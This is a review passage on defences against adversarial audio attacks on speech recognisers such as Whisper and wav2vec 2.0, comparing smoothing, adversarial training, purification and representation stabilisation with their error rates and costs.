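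On present evidence, I think the second row is most likely, with a small improvement of perhaps a few decibels. The SpeechBrain comparison and the small benefit of 1,000 hours of Polish both support this.

It is harder to explain why the larger Whisper models resist attacks better, since all sizes take the same number of audio samples as input and were trained on the same data with the same objective. Larger models may rely on more robust features, or PGD may simply have more trouble finding attacks that work on them. Running much longer and more varied attacks on every size would show how much of the difference is real.

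## Attempts to add adversarial robustness and what they cost, 2022–2026

Ordinary training does not penalise a speech recognition model for responding to sounds computed to cause transcription errors, so developers who want protection have to add it. The main options are adding random noise to the audio, training on adversarial examples, and cleaning the audio before transcription. Each lowers the error rate under at least some attacks, but most raise it on ordinary speech.

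How well a defence works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. If a tester computes perturbations on the undefended model, a good result may only mean that the defence stops those particular perturbations. An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account and searches for new ones that get past it.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to every recording before the model processes it, so an attacker needs a perturbation that works with most samples of the noise. A smoothed classifier runs on many noisy copies and returns the most common label, but transcripts are harder to combine. When Olivier and Raj (2021) tried 100 noisy copies of a recording in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, they typically got 100 different transcripts. So they transcribed 16 copies, lined up the words and took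 the most common word at each position.

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Choose a sentence s and a tolerance k, and let p be the share of noisy copies whose transcripts have a WER below k when measured against s. If p is above one half, then more than half of the noisy copies will still meet that standard after the attacker adds any perturbation δ with

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into standard deviations (2.33 for 99%).

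The guarantee holds however the attacker computes the perturbation, but it covers only very faint ones. With noise at σ = 0.02, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, most LibriSpeech recordings have an SNR of 7–11 dB, which implies that ten seconds of speech has a norm of about 22. If 99% of the noisy copies meet the standard, the guarantee extends to perturbations with a norm of 0.047, or an SNR of about 54 dB. A perturbation at 40 dB has a norm almost five times that limit. Covering it would require noise about 5 dB stronger than the speech, which would ruin most transcripts.

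The guarantee can also apply to an incorrect sentence s if the model consistently mistranscribes a recording. Estimating p with enough confidence takes tens of thousands of transcriptions of each recording, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible for a large recogniser. The practical case for smoothing therefore depends on its performance in tests.

### Smoothing on Whisper

In their 2022 study, Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on Whisper base. These are the WERs in percent:

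| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

Smoothing with noise of 0.02 removed most of the damage at 40 dB but nearly tripled the WER on clean speech. Noise of 0.03 was worse in every column. On these figures, smoothing lowers the average WER only if more than about one recording in ten contains a 40 dB attack. A service that is rarely attacked would make more errors overall with smoothing, but might accept them if a single successful attack could do serious harm.

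The 21.4% may also be too low, because the paper does not describe adapting PGD to the defence. Random noise in the input makes each gradient less reliable, but an adaptive attacker can average the gradients over many noise samples. In 2021, Olivier and Raj averaged over 16 samples to attack a smoothed version of Deep Speech 2, a CTC model, which raised the WER at 35 dB from 29% to 34%. A similar increase on Whisper would leave most of the benefit intact, but this is a guess, since Deep Speech 2 is a very different model.

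The 2021 defence also included further training on noisy speech. Under the adaptive attack at 35 dB, the defence reduced Deep Speech 2's WER from 63% to 34%, but the WER on clean speech rose from 8% to 14%. Targeted attacks could still produce something close to the chosen sentence, but their mean SNR fell from 27 dB to 8 dB, so the attacker needed about nine times the amplitude, which makes the perturbation easy to hear.

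Smoothing suits recognisers that already cope well with random noise, because it adds noise to every recording. With noise of 0.02 and no attack, Deep Speech 2 had a WER of 63% before it trained on noisy speech and 16% afterwards. Whisper base reached 9.6% without that training. Broad training data alone gives little protection against PGD, but it greatly reduces the accuracy that smoothing loses on clean speech. Larger Whisper models tolerate white noise better than base does, so they should lose even less.

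### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each recording:

minimise, over the weights θ, the average of [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

One cycle of training works like this:

1. Take a small batch of recordings with their correct transcripts.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD to find a harmful perturbation for each recording.
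3. Add the perturbations but keep the correct transcripts, and compute the loss. Many versions include the clean recordings too.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with another batch, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

Searching for perturbations takes most of the time in adversarial training. Each step of PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the whole model, so ten steps add roughly ten times the work of an ordinary update. The increase in training time can be somewhat smaller in practice. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium on 30 hours of Polish, one pass through the data took 0.42 hours normally and 2.91 hours with adversarial training. Adversarial training does not make the model slower to run once it is trained.

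In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020), an early and encouraging test on transcription, attacks raised an ordinary model's WER to as much as 90%. After adversarial training, the WER under attack was 55%, and the WER on ordinary speech had fallen from 18.3% to 16.5%.

Adversarial training has made later recognisers more robust to attack but less accurate on clean speech. Across the four models and three languages that Nafez and colleagues tested, it more than halved the WER under attack compared with ordinary further training. But it raised the average WER on clean speech from 16.4% to 20.3%, and WER rose in all twelve combinations of model and language. The public models had averaged 24.5% before any further training, so adversarial training still improved them on average, but by only about half as much as ordinary further training did.

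Doubling the number of training passes through the Polish data reduced Whisper medium's WER under attack only slightly, from 44.0% to 41.5%.

### Protection that depends on secret weights

Those attacks were generated on the public model, not the adversarially trained one. Nafez and colleagues designed a defence, TransferBreaker, for this situation, in which a company keeps its adapted weights private. It computes about half of the training perturbations on the unchanged public model, and the rest from a mix of that model's gradients and those of the model being trained. It also adds a penalty that pulls the encoder's output for a perturbed recording towards the public model's output for the clean one.

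TransferBreaker reduced average WER to 27.8% under attacks generated with the public model, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. It also lowered accuracy on clean speech less, with an average WER of 18.9%. Training took about 12 times as long as ordinary further training.

Much of this protection disappears as the attacker learns more. These are WERs in percent for models defended with TransferBreaker:

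| What the attacker has | Whisper medium, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| The public model | 24.2 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 32.7 |
| A copy trained with the same defence on other speech | 44.1 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 48.9 |
| A copy trained with the same defence on the same speech | 48.6 | 49.1 | 45.2 | 53.4 |
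| The defended model's own weights | 57.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 61.0 |

When attackers had the model's weights, the damage they did to models defended with TransferBreaker was within 0.6 points of the damage they did to models defended with standard adversarial training. The method is therefore useful for private models but has no advantage over standard adversarial training for a developer who publishes the weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper.

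More than half of the words are still wrong in the last row. However, these attacks were allowed to be much louder than those in the smoothing test (27 dB against 40 dB), so the figures do not show that smoothing is the better defence.

Liao and colleagues compared four versions of adversarial training on Whisper small, and the training appeared to make the model much more robust. WER under PGD attack fell from 61.1% to between 8.1% and 9.8%, and the muting sounds, which had raised WER to 99.5%, had almost no effect. WER on clean speech rose by only about one point, from 4.8% to 5.7–5.9%.

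However, Liao's group used the undefended model to compute every attack. The near-perfect result against muting shows that the old sounds stopped working, but an attacker with the new weights could search for another. Even without such a search, a stronger attack related to PGD produced WERs of 30% to 39%. Training on small changes to the waveform gave almost no protection against the group's own attack on learned speech features, which makes a different kind of change. That attack produced WERs of 67% to 71%, compared with 75% on the undefended model.

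*Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Speech Foundation Model with Vulnerable Attention Consistency Regularization* (Wang, Wu and Liu) also applies adversarial training to a large pretrained speech model for transcription. It adds a regularisation term that encourages consistency in the model's attention.

### Cleaning the audio first

Purification methods are meant to remove the perturbation from the recording without changing the recogniser. The simplest use a filter, a denoiser or MP3 compression. Diffusion purifiers first add noise, which helps to mask the perturbation, and then use a generative model to reconstruct clean speech.

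Transcription is a more important test of a defence than sound quality, because a recogniser can be sensitive to sounds that hardly affect perceived quality. The sound quality of an attacked recording is also easy to improve. For example, the network in *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) raised the estimated quality of such recordings from 1.13 to 2.78 on the PESQ scale.

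Nafez and colleagues put two purifiers in front of Whisper medium after ordinary further training:

| Defence | Polish, no attack | Polish, under attack | Portuguese, no attack | Portuguese, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| CleanUNet, a speech denoiser | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |

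The denoiser did little harm to recognition of clean speech but left most of the damage from the attack. The diffusion purifier removed more of the damage but more than doubled the WER on clean speech. Adversarial training did better than the diffusion purifier in every column.

On English audiobooks, purification looked much more useful. Liao's group put AudioPure, a diffusion purifier, in front of Whisper small. WER rose only from 4.8% to 6.2% on clean speech and fell from 61.1% to 8.4% under PGD. It was still 42.4% under the strongest waveform attack and 70.9% under the feature attack. The loss of accuracy may have been larger in Polish and Portuguese because a purifier is itself a trained model and can generalise poorly to speech unlike its training data. The two groups also used different purifiers and test recordings.

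Liao's results for Chinese are inconclusive. With AudioPure, Whisper small's character error rate was 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% on recordings with a muting sound. The attack is unlikely to have improved the transcripts that much, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

All of these purifier tests used perturbations computed without the purifier. An adaptive attacker can compute gradients through the purifier and recogniser together. If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker can approximate one, for instance by computing gradients as though that step left the audio unchanged. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, cite earlier work in which attackers bypassed purifiers by differentiating through them.

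One test put a denoiser in front of a spoken-dialogue model that listens and talks at the same time. The attacker knew about the denoiser and tried to force a chosen response with a perturbation below the masking threshold. The denoiser reduced the attack's success rate from 91.7% to 53.7%, so it gave some protection, but the attack still succeeded more often than not.

### Limiting movement and widening the margin

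The methods so far treat the model as one function from audio to text. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (October 2026) instead examined how an attack shifts the model's internal representation of a recording. They worked with classification tasks, such as recognising a spoken command, in which the model chooses one label for the whole recording.

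Their systems use a pretrained speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, whose weights stay fixed while a small classifier learns the task. The classifier takes a weighted mixture of the model's layers, averaged over time. Call this mixture z(x). An attack moves it by

r = z(x + δ) − z(x)

The classifier divides the space of possible mixtures into regions, one per label. Let m(x) be the distance from z(x) to the nearest boundary of the correct region. The label cannot change if

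‖r‖ < m(x)

because the mixture has not moved far enough to reach a boundary. A larger movement may also be harmless if it goes along the boundary or away from it, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It leaves a defender with two things to do: make r smaller and make m larger.

Mousavi and colleagues ran adversarial training on 100 hours of unlabelled speech to make the outputs of the model's internal layers change less under perturbation. At each step, they used PGD to search for a perturbation that changed these outputs, with most weight on the layers that changed most, and then trained the model to reduce that change. They included all the layers because different tasks use different ones, and stabilising only the final layer would leave the others free to change. Limiting the largest change in any layer also limits the change in any weighted average of the layers.

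A model could reduce movement by shrinking all its representations towards one point, but this would bring the representations of different labels close together. The researchers therefore penalised changes to the representation of clean speech. With this penalty, movement fell by 82% and accuracy under attack improved by 43.8 points. Without it, movement fell by 93%, but accuracy under attack improved by only 13.5 points.

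The method trains a classifier for each task on clean speech, then widens its margins. Ordinary classification loss can fall because the classifier's weights grow, which makes the classifier more confident without moving any boundary. To avoid this, the method divides the difference between two classes' scores by the size of the difference between their weights, which gives the distance to the boundary. The margin-widening stage adjusts only the classifier and needs no adversarial recordings.

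The table gives the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 in percent. The first number in each cell is for clean speech. The second is the share of recordings that the model still classified correctly under all four attacks with an SNR limit of 30 dB.

| Method | Keywords | Intent of a command | Speaker identity | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2 / 5.5 | 94.1 / 2.7 | 87.6 / 0.5 | 67.5 / 0.8 |
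| Final layer stabilised | 92.5 / 38.2 | 91.2 / 36.1 | 84.1 / 15.6 | 64.8 / 9.8 |
| All layers stabilised | 93.7 / 62.2 | 92.8 / 61.0 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 65.2 / 26.5 |
| All layers stabilised, margins widened | 92.3 / 67.4 | 91.6 / 66.7 | 83.6 / 37.7 | 64.0 / 29.6 |
| Full adversarial training for the task | 91.0 / 82.9 | 90.8 / 77.5 | 82.1 / 53.0 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

For keywords, the complete method raised accuracy under attack from 5.5% to 67.4% but lowered accuracy on clean speech by 2.9 points. Full adversarial training reached 82.9% under attack, with slightly lower accuracy on clean speech. Results on HuBERT and WavLM were similar. Across all three models and four tasks, the complete method gained an average of 50.4 points under attack and lost 3.2 on clean speech.

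The stabilised model can be reused for different tasks. Stabilising it took 18.9 hours on one graphics card, and each task then needed another 0.37 hours. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so stabilising the model once takes less computing time in total for two or more tasks.

The evaluation is fairly strong because two of the four attacks targeted the defence itself, and more steps or restarts did not lower accuracy further. But the results do not guarantee robustness. A proof would require knowing the largest movement that any permitted perturbation could cause, and attacks find only some large movements.

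None of these tasks is transcription. A keyword classifier makes one decision from an average over the whole recording, whereas a recogniser makes many that depend on particular moments. The training limits average squared movement across frames, so in a ten-second recording with 500 frames, a single frame could move about 22 times as far as the root-mean-square average if the others stayed still. This might not affect a keyword classifier much, but it could change a word in a transcript, and Whisper's decoder could then add further errors.

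There is some evidence that the idea also works in speech recognition. TransferBreaker's penalty on the encoder's output works in a similar way, and adding it lowered Whisper medium's WER under attack in Polish from 28.4% to 24.2% and its WER on clean speech from 12.8% to 12.0%. The gain is much smaller than in classification, but TransferBreaker already included adversarial training before the penalty was added.

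### Gains and costs of the defences

Shamsaie and Modarressi provide a rare comparison of several defences on one model, against attackers who knew about each defence. Adding noise to the input reduced the success rate of forced responses from 91.7% to 28.9%, adversarial training reduced it to 19.4%, and their own defence to 8.3%.

That defence adds noise during training to the audio and to the internal codes that represent it, and penalises changes in the model's output. It needs no attacked recordings and took 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training. Surprisingly, it beat adversarial training against white-box attacks. The attacker had to approximate gradients through the step that rounds the audio to codes, so a better search might do more damage. However, the same approximation worked very well on the undefended model. A version with a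 formal guarantee covered only perturbations about 26 dB below the masking threshold, much fainter than the attacks in these tests.

The table below covers different models, attacks and sound levels, so small differences between rows are hard to interpret. "Errors" means WER unless a row lists another measure.

| Defence and test | Threat covered in the test | Errors under attack, before and after | Errors on clean speech, before and after | Computing cost | Adaptive attack? |
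|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Whisper base | PGD at 40 dB | 80.4% → 21.4% | 3.4% → 9.6% | Adding noise to each input | None described |
| Smoothing with noise training and voting, Deep Speech 2 | PGD at 35 dB | 63% → 34% | 8% → 14% | Short extra training; 16 transcriptions per recording | Yes |
| Standard adversarial training, four recognisers | Attacks from the public model at 27 dB | 92.6% → 42.8% | 16.4% → 20.3% | About 7 times the training time | Yes, on two models: 54–62% |
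| TransferBreaker, four recognisers | Attacks from the public model at 27 dB | 92.6% → 27.8% | 16.4% → 18.9% | About 12 times the training time | Yes, on two models: 55–61% |
| Diffusion purifier, Whisper medium in Polish | Attacks from the public model at 27 dB | 86.7% → 51.8% | 9.6% → 23.1% | A generative model run on each recording | No |
| Stabilised layers and wider margins, keywords | Four attacks at 30 dB | Wrong labels: 94.5% → 32.6% | Wrong labels: 4.8% → 7.7% | 18.9 hours once, 0.37 per task | Yes |
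| Noise in audio and codes, spoken dialogue | Perturbations below the masking threshold | Forced responses: 91.7% → 8.3% | 7.4% → 7.7% | 1.4 times the training time | Yes |

No defence in the table comes close to restoring normal transcription accuracy against an attacker who has the defended model's weights. The lowest failure rate, 8.3%, comes from the spoken-dialogue test, in which the attacker had to force a particular response.

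### Does adversarial training improve generalisation?

Olivier and Raj found that Whisper's ability to generalise had not made it resistant to adversarial attacks. They ended their study by suggesting that adversarial training might help speech recognisers generalise better, or equally well from less data, because adversarially robust models often generalise better to new domains.

The best evidence for this in speech comes from models defended with TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues tested them on Polish recordings with background chatter at an SNR of 15 dB and on recordings compressed with an old mobile-phone codec. These are the WERs in percent:

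| Model and training | Clean speech | Chatter | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Whisper medium, defended | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, defended | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS-1B, ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS-1B, defended | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

The defended models had higher error rates on clean speech but lower ones in five of the six altered conditions. Because the error rates themselves were lower, the gains were not a side effect of starting from a worse score. The exception was Whisper medium in chatter, which it already handled well without the defence.

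The comparison lacks an obvious control: a model trained with ordinary random noise. The perturbations used in training were a kind of hiss, at an SNR of 22 dB, so random noise might have produced the same improvement with a small fraction of the computation.

Other studies also report benefits. The hybrid model of 2020 became more accurate on ordinary speech after adversarial training and slightly better in white noise. Also in 2020, Yang and colleagues concluded that training on adversarial examples could improve a recogniser's generalisation. *MetaCORA* (2026), which combines adversarial and contrastive training with a learned curriculum, gives Whisper a lower WER than standard further training, including in noise. Removing any one component made the results worse, so the benefit cannot be credited to adversarial examples alone.

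By contrast, adversarial training increased errors on clean speech in all of Nafez's comparisons and in Liao's English tests. Both groups started with strong pretrained recognisers, whereas the hybrid model started with a WER of 18.3%. Perturbed recordings may help a weaker model as other data augmentation does, by making a limited dataset more varied. A model that has already learned from a huge range of speech has less to gain from this, and may lose useful but fragile features. Taori and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training helped image models with some natural shifts, but usually not enough to make up for the accuracy they lost.

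Most of the speech evidence also concerns noise and compression, whereas Olivier and Raj's suggestion was about new domains, such as unfamiliar accents, topics and ways of speaking. To test it, researchers could train three versions of one recogniser on LibriSpeech, using clean recordings for the first, added random noise for the second, and adversarial perturbations at the same SNR for the third. They could then compare the three on TED talks, accented speech and conversations at home. If the adversarial version beat the random-noise version, adversarial training would help generalisation in a way that random noise, which takes less compute, does not.
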